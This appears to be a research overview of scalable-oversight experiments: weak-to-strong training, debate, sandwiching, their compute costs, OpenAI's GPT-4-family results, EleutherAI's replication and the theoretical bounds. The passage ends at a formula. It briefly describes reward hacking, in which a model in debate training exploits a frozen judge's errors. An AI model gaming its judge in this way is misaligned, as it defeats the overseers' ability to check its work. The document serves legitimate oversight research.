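# What weak-to-strong and debate experiments cost, who could run them, and what small-model results show

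## What the experiments need: models of different strength, correct answers and judges

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Developers need such methods because they train current models using human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably tell whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

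Researchers cannot easily study this situation directly. One reason, given in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), was that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Even with such a system, researchers would need the right answers to check whether a method of supervision worked, and nobody has those for a task that no human can evaluate. Researchers therefore study an analogous case, in which a supervisor oversees a system stronger than itself on tasks with known answers, and they use those answers to grade the outcome. The difference in ability between the supervisor and the system is called the capability gap.

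An early plan of this kind is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues worked out in detail. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated and mistaken material, and non-clinicians must get reliable advice from it without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. In an inner loop, the non-experts prompt or train the model until they are satisfied. Experts then compare the result with a model that they have supervised themselves. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the method of supervision and start again. They want a method that succeeds on the first attempt, before any expert has checked the result, because nobody could do that check for a system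 stronger than every expert.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the plan for their first experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and the answer key of an existing multiple-choice test replaced the experts. Later designs often also replace the non-experts with a weaker model.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues' design needs a small pretrained model, a large pretrained model and a dataset with correct labels, but no human participants. The researcher sets aside part of the dataset for testing and splits the rest in half.

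1. The researcher fine-tunes the small model (that is, continues its training on one particular task) on the first half, with the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels the second half, and makes mistakes.
2. The researcher fine-tunes the large model on the weak supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when its supervision is good.
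4. All three models take the same test.

Nothing in step 2 tells the large model which labels are wrong, and a student that fitted them perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's errors. The reason for hope is that a large pretrained model may already represent the task well. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task the researcher means; they do not have to teach it. When the student does better than the model that labelled for it, Burns and colleagues speak of weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

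PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In an invented example, the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student gains 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student matches its supervisor, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

PGR does not measure the size of the gap, which matters when comparing experiments. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 64%, a student at 62% has a PGR of 0.5 after a gain of only two points. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes that PGR by 0.25, compared with 0.05 in the first example. PGR is therefore noisy when the two models have similar accuracy.

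Burns and colleagues also give two reasons their setup may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what human raters would say, including their mistakes, while today's large models have had no special practice at predicting small ones. The large models' pretraining data also probably contained human-level answers to many of these tasks, and ability learned from such examples may be easier to draw out than ability that goes beyond anything in the training text.

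### Debate

Debate is the older proposal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game for two AI debaters and a human judge. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The developer trains a model through self-play, having copies of it play against each other and reinforcing whatever wins. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

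The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents think decisive, not every consideration for and against each destination.

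An analogy from complexity theory explains why a weak judge might be enough. Let H be a judge who can carry out only short (polynomial-time) computations. Alone, H can settle questions of the form H(q), which make up the class P. If a model supplies an answer x for H to check, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. If an opponent then adds a rebuttal y, the form is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the two sides alternate for a number of statements that grows polynomially with the length of the question, and both play optimally, H can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

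For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, a range too large for the judge to search. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half again. After about n rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies. The analogies assume optimal play, and it is an empirical question how close trained models and human judges come to it.

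Many later experiments use a simplified form of the debate game. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024), each question has two possible answers, the researchers assign one to each debater, and the score is the judge's accuracy against the answer key. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, wrong half the time, and the judge questions it before deciding. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer so often, so they also test the judge without help. The unaided judge's score corresponds to the weak supervisor's score in weak-to-strong experiments. If debate beats consultancy but not the unaided judge, it has not improved supervision.

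*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) moves the task closer to training. A stronger model proposes an answer, and a weaker judge labels it from the answer alone, after a consultancy, or after reading a critic's side of the argument. Kenton and colleagues ran an inference-only experiment, in which they prompted and sampled from models but trained none. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses the judge's verdicts to train the stronger model by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), while the judge stays frozen. This creates a danger of reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Unlike a weak supervisor, which writes its labels once before the student's training begins, a judge in debate training scores new text throughout, so the stronger model has many chances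 to find out what misleads it.

### What the researcher pays for

Pretraining is by far the largest item. The usual measure is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the common rule for it. Running a token (a word or part of a word) forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. That makes six, so

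training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens thus takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that researchers differ over whether to count the parameters of the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers; the choice matters most for small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a large model usually costs tens of millions of dollars and can take months of compute time.

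Plotting a result against scale requires a model series, which is a set of models of the same design at several sizes. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, approximates training tokens as proportional to parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. In a series of eight models, each twice the size of the last, the largest would then take three quarters of all the pretraining compute. Anyone who has already paid for the largest model can therefore add the smaller ones at modest extra cost.

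Fine-tuning follows the same rule with far fewer tokens. Two passes over 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each come to 4 million tokens, which for the 8-billion-parameter model takes one 250,000th of the compute of the pretraining above. Each run takes little compute, but an experiment can need many runs. A series of k model sizes contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs of a weaker and a stronger model, so eight sizes give 28 pairs. Running every pair on 22 language datasets, as many as Burns and colleagues used, takes 28 × 22 = 616 student runs.

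Training seven sizes as supervisors adds 154 runs, and training ceilings for seven sizes adds another 154, for a total of 924. Trying a second training method on the students adds 616. Repeating everything three times to measure chance variation brings the count to 4,620, compared with three runs for a single pair of models on a single dataset. Even so, 616 runs at the 8-billion-parameter size would use only about a quarter of 1% of the compute used to pretrain that model. For a group that starts from finished models, staff time and the hardware to hold the largest student may well be the tighter limits.

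Debate experiments use their compute to generate text. A three-round debate takes seven model calls, six for the statements and one for the verdict. Researchers can use best-of-N as a stand-in for training that takes less compute. They sample N versions of each statement and keep the one a judge scores highest. With N at 16, a debate requires 96 statements instead of six, and a judge has to score each one. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls for 1,152 questions, or some 4,300 per question, because they tested many combinations of protocols, judges and settings.

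Human judges must be paid, and their work takes time. Bowman and colleagues hired two groups of five people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company that also selected and trained them, and each person worked through 100 questions. Samples of this size are small for measuring accuracy, since 100 independent judgments leave a standard error of up to five percentage points. Kenton and colleagues used models as judges instead, to save money and iterate faster. Irving and colleagues had foreseen the problem in 2018 and suggested training a model to predict the human verdict, reasoning that judging a debate is easier than conducting one.

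Both designs also need questions with known answers. Weak-to-strong experiments use the correct answers to train the supervisor and the ceiling model and to run the final test. The student's training must not benefit from them, even indirectly. EleutherAI therefore uses weak labels to decide when to stop training the student, and Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" to use the correct ones for this. Debates with assigned sides need the correct answers to give one debater the right side and to score the judge. Existing benchmarks provide correct answers for free, but for harder questions somebody has to pay experts to write them.

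### Ways to produce a capability gap

The gap itself can come from several sources, and they differ a good deal in price.

| Supervisor or judge | What it costs | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | A second model, ideally from the same series | A supervisor with less knowledge and skill |
| An older model | A download or a usage fee | A supervisor that progress has overtaken |
| A model or person who cannot see a text that the debaters can read | Little beyond a dataset with source texts | A supervisor without the evidence |
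| A model denied its reasoning steps | Nothing extra; it generates less text | A supervisor with little time to think |
| A non-expert person | Wages, recruitment and training | The human supervisor of a more capable system |

A smaller model from the same series gives the cleanest comparison, because size is then the main difference. An older model usually differs in its training data and methods too, so a researcher cannot tell which of these produced the gap. Kenton and colleagues mixed the two approaches, using copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 as debaters and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as weaker judges.

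Hiding a text from the judge creates an information asymmetry, even when judge and debaters are copies of one model. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges had only limited access to the source material, and the debaters quoted evidence from it. Kenton and colleagues object that this limit is artificial. Superhuman systems will presumably exceed people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, whereas a judge who lacks only a document can follow any argument once he has seen the relevant passage. Success with a hidden text is therefore weak evidence that debate would help a judge who could read everything and still not understand it.

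A newer way to weaken a model is to stop it from reasoning before it answers. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026), an overseer reads another model's reasoning on competition mathematics and can only output a signal to continue or stop. The overseer keeps all its knowledge, so it is more like a person who has to answer quickly than one who doesn't know the subject.

The gap in ability between supervisor and model is most realistic, and hardest to control, when the supervisors are people. Bowman and colleagues created one such gap with a time limit, allowing five minutes for questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They excluded one participant in each group of five from the results because that person had outscored the model without help, and the experiment was meant to test supervision of a stronger system.

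### Three kinds of access

The experiments a group can run depend on its access to models as well as its budget. API access means paying to use a model over the internet, without getting its parameters and usually without being free to train it. This is enough for prompted debates and consultancies, including debates between very strong models. It also allows a makeshift form of weak-to-strong learning, in which the researcher puts a few examples with weak labels into the prompt. Burns and colleagues tried this alongside fine-tuning, but they suspect it is less informative, because prompting may work especially well on tasks that already appeared in the model's pretraining data.

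Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and, with sufficient hardware, train it further. EleutherAI used open-weight models for all three weak-to-strong roles and saved memory with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Researchers can also train debaters this way, but they are limited to model sizes that developers have released and that their machines can hold.

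A laboratory's own training system removes both limits. Its staff can fine-tune the strongest models and pretrain whatever series of models they need on the same data. They can also use data that the company does not share. Burns and colleagues worked with unreleased base models from the GPT-4 family, and one of their three tasks relied on the proprietary human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict what raters will prefer. They published their code, which other groups can run on models they can download, but not on the same models or comparisons.

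## OpenAI's 2023 study with models from the GPT-4 family

OpenAI published the first large weak-to-strong experiment in December 2023, and Burns and colleagues presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2024. The study mainly required a long series of models, which very few organisations could have trained.

### The models and the three tasks

All the models were base models, which OpenAI had pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as assistants. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining dataset. GPT-4, the largest, took roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues plot each model's size as a fraction of GPT-4's compute and give no parameter counts.

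The "GPT-2-level" supervisor often mentioned in connection with the study is a small model from the GPT-4 family that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The study did not use GPT-2 itself, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Using those older models would have mixed differences in training data with differences in size.

The language task consisted of 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and tweet sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. For multiple-choice datasets, the model was given a question with one candidate answer and classified that answer as correct or incorrect. Each test set had equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing scored 50%.

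The chess task used puzzles from lichess.org. Each puzzle has one best first move, which the model had to write out. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the models were already familiar with chess.

The reward-modelling task is the closest to what developers do in RLHF. The model reads a conversation and two possible replies, and predicts which reply a human rater preferred. The data were the private comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the model predicted correctly. They did not train an assistant against the reward model, so the study cannot show whether an assistant would learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

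While developing their methods, the researchers repeatedly checked student models against the correct answers, which created a risk of choosing methods that happened to suit the test. To limit this risk, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

### Plain fine-tuning

The student did better than its supervisor in nearly every pairing of sizes. How much of the gap it closed depended heavily on the task.

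| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning, 2023 | Effect of a larger student, same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps; often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 0.4 across narrow gaps | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

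In a February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues gave one language example in which the GPT-2-level supervisor was about 62% accurate and GPT-4 trained on correct labels was about 90% accurate. In that example, a PGR of 0.5 would mean the student was about 76% accurate.

PGR compares a student with its supervisor, so it can be positive even when training on the weak labels has made the strong model worse. Burns and colleagues also tested the chess models without fine-tuning, because they already had some skill at chess. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model before fine-tuning.

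The reward-modelling result matters most for current practice, and it is the poorest of the three. In the December 2023 version, Burns and colleagues took their results as evidence that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. They changed this to "may scale poorly" in the ICML version, which fits the evidence better because they never ran the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF.

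### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the weak labels, errors included. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction converted to a yes or no, equal to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The training program resets t for every batch so that exactly half the questions count as yes. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

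The formula is equivalent to training the student on a single blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.2 and the student predicts yes, which counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Once α has reached 0.75, the target is always closer to the student's answer than to the opposite one, even if the supervisor gives the opposite answer a probability of 1. The weak labels have the most influence early in training, while α is small and the student is still learning what the task is.

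The confidence loss reinforces the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so it should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. The results fit that expectation. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In the example from the talk, that would raise the student's score from 69% to about 84%. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

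Burns and colleagues are not entirely clear about the size of the improvement. For plain fine-tuning of GPT-4, they report about 50% with a GPT-2-level supervisor in their introduction, and 25% with the smallest supervisor. Both figures could be right if the smallest supervisor was weaker than GPT-2, but they give "nearly 80%" as the improved result in both cases.

A PGR of 0.8 can also make the resulting model seem closer to GPT-4 than it was. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues placed that model somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks, so the remaining fifth of the accuracy gap corresponded to at least one generation of models.

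Burns and colleagues said in their talk that the method lowered accuracy on two or three of the 22 datasets. These tended to be datasets where larger models did not reliably do better even with correct labels. The method also did not help with reward modelling. As published, it does not suit chess, because setting its threshold requires knowing what share of the answers should be yes, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

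### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

Bootstrapping was the method that worked for chess. Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between a very small model and a very large one. The smallest model labels puzzles for the next, which then labels a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the one above it, and so on up to the largest. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the size gap widened, whereas under plain fine-tuning it levelled off. The largest students gained most.

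This makes sense for chess, where students recovered much of the gap when it was narrow but little when it was wide, so several narrow steps work better than one wide step. On the other two tasks, PGR did not fall as the gap widened, so there was less reason to expect a benefit. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping improved results slightly on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling.

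Burns and colleagues suspected that reward modelling went badly because a base model has no ready-made representation of which reply a rater would prefer. They tried generative fine-tuning, in which the student is first trained to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad replies, without seeing the ratings. It is then trained on the weak labels. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. They acknowledge a possible flaw in this test, since people or stronger models had written some of the replies and the student may have learned something about good replies from the text itself.

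OpenAI's researchers raised the PGR for reward modelling to between 0.3 and 0.4 only by also stopping training at the best point, which they identified using the correct labels. The result shows how much a good stopping rule might help, but they had no such rule.

Several standard remedies for noisy labels, including dropout, averaging the model's weights over training, and low-rank fine-tuning, did not improve results. Training the student only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues caution that they did not fully tune every method.

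### What the long series made visible

With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language datasets and less of it on chess. A researcher with only one small and one large model could not have seen either trend, because that pair gives a single PGR for each task. A researcher who tested several student sizes on only one of the tasks would have seen a trend that did not hold on the other.

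The confidence loss slightly reduced accuracy for small students, so a group with access only to those models might reasonably have dropped the method. It helped a lot only when a much weaker model supervised a very large one. Similarly, putting a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt worked poorly for small students, but matched or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either.

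In reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Accuracy usually rose throughout training when the gap was narrow.

Burns and colleagues often used linear probes, which train only a simple classifier on the internal activations of an unchanged pretrained model. Probes were much faster to train than full models and showed similar trends. The confidence loss and bootstrapping both first looked promising in probe experiments. The researchers also tuned their methods' settings on the smaller models before running GPT-4. Probing a model requires access to its activations, so the probes saved training time but still required the large models.

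### What other groups could repeat

Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the main experiment, which relied on unreleased models and private data. Burns and colleagues named the 22 language datasets but replaced the names with shuffled numbers in their plots for confidentiality. Readers therefore cannot tell which datasets the confidence loss worked well on.

OpenAI released code with the paper, alongside a grants programme for outside researchers. SourceForge's *Weak-to-Strong*, a listing for a mirror of that code, describes software that fine-tunes language models on yes-or-no tasks, with several confidence losses and a separate module for image recognition. According to the listing, the code is not fully tested and should produce only "qualitatively similar results". EleutherAI later repeated the language experiment with two small open models. Outside researchers could not check the study's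 most striking result, which was for GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor.

### Human knowledge in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their setup may be easier than the real problem, one of which they call pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text very probably contained science questions much like those in the tests, so training on the weak labels may only have brought out answers the model had already seen.

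To test this, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment in image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. The researchers trained a linear probe on each DINO model using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, then tested each probe on another 10,000.

AlexNet scored 56.6%. A DINO ResNet-50 model reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. A stronger DINO model, ViT-B/8, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. Its PGR was only 0.42, although it gained nearly twice as many points over AlexNet.

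So a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen labelled examples in pretraining, which answers part of the objection. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, and the categories are human ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about abilities that no person has.

### Errors that are easy to copy

The other objection is that future models, unlike the students in this study, will probably have had long practice at predicting their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. Under plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the supervisors' errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This may partly explain why PGR rose with student size on the language datasets.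 If future models can easily predict human errors, that advantage could shrink or disappear.

The researchers then simulated different kinds of errors. In one experiment, they took the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it improved on the supervisor only slightly. In a second experiment, they started with correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student trained on these labels was far more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third, they added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student filtered out the noise but kept the systematic errors, so it reached about the accuracy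 the supervisor had before the noise was added.

Full fine-tuning gave similar results. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different patterns of error, for example by flipping the labels of the longest questions or the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident. PGR varied widely among the sets. Students learned an easy pattern, such as wrong labels on long questions, much faster than they learned a small model's ordinary mistakes.

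In the harshest test, the researchers made it trivial for the student to copy the supervisor by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The 0.046 figure has a margin of ±0.108, so it is hard to distinguish from no gain, though the confidence loss still helped on several datasets.

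This is an extreme case. A real student would have to work out from the question alone how a person would get it wrong, whereas this one was given the answer in its input. Human errors presumably fall somewhere between this case and random noise, but they are unlikely to be close to random, since people share misconceptions and tend to get the same hard questions wrong. The simulations therefore support the objection more than they answer it. They show that the gain depends on errors being hard to copy, and that the best method in the study gives little protection when errors are easy to copy.

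A related problem is that people may label easy examples well and hard ones badly. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy chess puzzles, using correct answers. Average accuracy improved, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher the models did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. This limit may not be general, because large models trained on the easy part of a language dataset often did well on the whole test.

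None of the simulations used labels from people. Burns and colleagues suggested a direct check for future work, in which people label examples outside their expertise and a strong model is trained on those labels.

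## EleutherAI's repeat with two small open models

In 2024, EleutherAI's interpretability team repeated the language part of OpenAI's study with one pair of open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The two models come from different developers and were trained on different data, whereas the models in OpenAI's series differed almost only in size.

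### Setup and main result

The team trained both models with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which adds a correction to a weight matrix W. The correction is the product of two thin matrices of added parameters, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, which EleutherAI chose, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many as W. This saves memory because training keeps gradients and running averages only for those 65,536 entries.

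EleutherAI used 25 datasets: the original 22, a second version of one of them (SciQ, a set of science questions), and two others. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, so there was almost no gap to recover.

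PGR was positive on all 21 other datasets. If a student were as likely to score below its supervisor as above it, this would happen about once in two million attempts. Some of the datasets resemble each other, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still an implausible explanation. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models, or on the supervisor and student having the same pretraining data.

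### The added methods

EleutherAI explains the effect in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence of the supervisor's behaviour than of the truth, but pretraining gave the student a strong prior in favour of the truth. On this view, methods that keep the student closer to its prior should help, and the team tried several.

In one experiment, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. The team also tried a loss that penalises uncertain predictions, and another that skips every example the student is already confident about. Neither was convincingly better than plain training.

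EleutherAI also experimented with probes on Llama's middle layer. The probes were either logistic regressions or nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an example based on the 50 most similar ones. EleutherAI tested the probes' own predictions, trained students on those predictions, and used the probes to find suspicious labels and drop about 10% of the data. All three methods did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, though the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets.

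The confidence loss, which had worked well for GPT-4, beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI's one-sided tests gave p = .135 (paired t-test) and p = .079 (Wilcoxon signed-rank test). Neither reached the usual 5% threshold, so the data are consistent with a small benefit or none. Counting wins alone would make the method look better, since a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. Both of EleutherAI's tests also account for the size of each difference, and their weaker results imply that the five losses tended to be larger than the gains.

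EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the student model's knowledge of these tasks. It also warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models. Because results varied so much between datasets, it concludes that anyone relying on weak-to-strong generalization would need to check the outcome with something more reliable than the original supervision.

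### Where the pair falls on OpenAI's scale

EleutherAI's explanation for the weak result with the confidence loss is that its two models fall in a range of compute where the original study also saw little effect. It marked their approximate position on Burns and colleagues' plot of PGR against compute, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of parameters. GPT-4 would then be 250 times the size of Llama 3 8B and would have taken 250² = 62,500 times as much compute to train. OpenAI's smallest model took about a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, so Llama 3 8B would have taken only about 160 times as much as that smallest model.

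The squared rule holds only if every model sees the same number of training tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B does not fit that assumption at all. Meta reported training it on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the usual rule,

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about right, GPT-4 took only 28 times as much compute to train as Llama 3 8B. That would put Llama near the top of OpenAI's series, with about 360,000 times the training compute of the smallest model.

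This undermines the explanation in its original form, because Llama was not a small student when measured by actual compute, and the students that the confidence loss helped were the large ones. But the figure of 28 overstates how close Llama was to GPT-4. Extra training data improves a small model with diminishing returns, so an 8-billion-parameter model is less capable than a larger one trained with the same compute. Llama's equivalent place in OpenAI's series is probably somewhere between the two figures, but compute alone can't locate it, because Llama has a different design and was trained on different data.

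A better explanation may be the narrow gap between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss helped little or did harm when the gap was small. By the squared rule, Llama took 16² = 256 times as much compute as Qwen. By the token-based rule, it took 16 times as much if both models saw the same number of tokens, and 160 times as much if Llama saw ten times as many. All three factors are far smaller than the ten-million-fold range that OpenAI covered.

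Results from one pair of models cannot show whether the size of the student or the width of the gap mattered. Testing a larger open student could have helped answer this. Pretraining compute for Llama 3 70B, which was trained on the same number of tokens as the 8B model, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within a factor of about three of the GPT-4 estimate. Fine-tuning the 70B model takes far more hardware than fine-tuning the 8B model, but costs far less than pretraining a model of that size.

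### What university theorists have proved

Several university groups have asked why a student should beat its supervisor at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a guarantee for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They define misfit as the same kind of difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's, and prove that

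student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The geometric proof treats each possible model as a point and assumes the student can only reach points within some set. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point in the set closest to the supervisor. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its points, and also contains the truth, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

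Disagreeing with the supervisor helps here because the student can represent the truth but not all of the supervisor's errors. Disagreement alone is not enough, since a student that guessed at random would also disagree. A student that can copy its supervisor exactly has zero misfit and no guaranteed gain, which is consistent with the simulations where OpenAI's students could copy their supervisors exactly and barely improved. The convexity condition holds when training changes only a final linear layer, but it generally fails for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the theorem does not directly cover EleutherAI's experiment. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and partly relaxes the convexity condition by letting the student blend several strong models.

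Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start instead from assumptions about the data. They assume that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same sentence, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. To copy one of the supervisor's errors, the student would then have to get many of these neighbours wrong too, so it would fit the supervisor's labels worse overall. In their example, the supervisor is a crude rule that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly and learn nothing more. A linear probe on SentenceBERT, a small model that represents the meaning of sentences, does better than the rule and also handles reviews containing neither word.

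In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's error cannot differ from the supervisor's by more than a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Ordinary training reduces that disagreement, so the closer the student gets to its training objective, the less it can improve on its supervisor. They tested this on judgments of which of two replies is less harmful, using four GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and four Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion. A given student did better with a more capable supervisor.

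None of these theorems predicts how the gain changes as models grow. In Charikar and colleagues' work, for instance, size matters only through its effect on how closely the student's internal representation can express the task. The theory therefore leaves open whether the confidence loss needs a large student or a wide gap.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

All three approaches imply that a student gains when its errors differ from its supervisor's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The team, mostly from universities and research institutes, reused EleutherAI's code and chose LoRA "due to budget constraints".

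Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a metric called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

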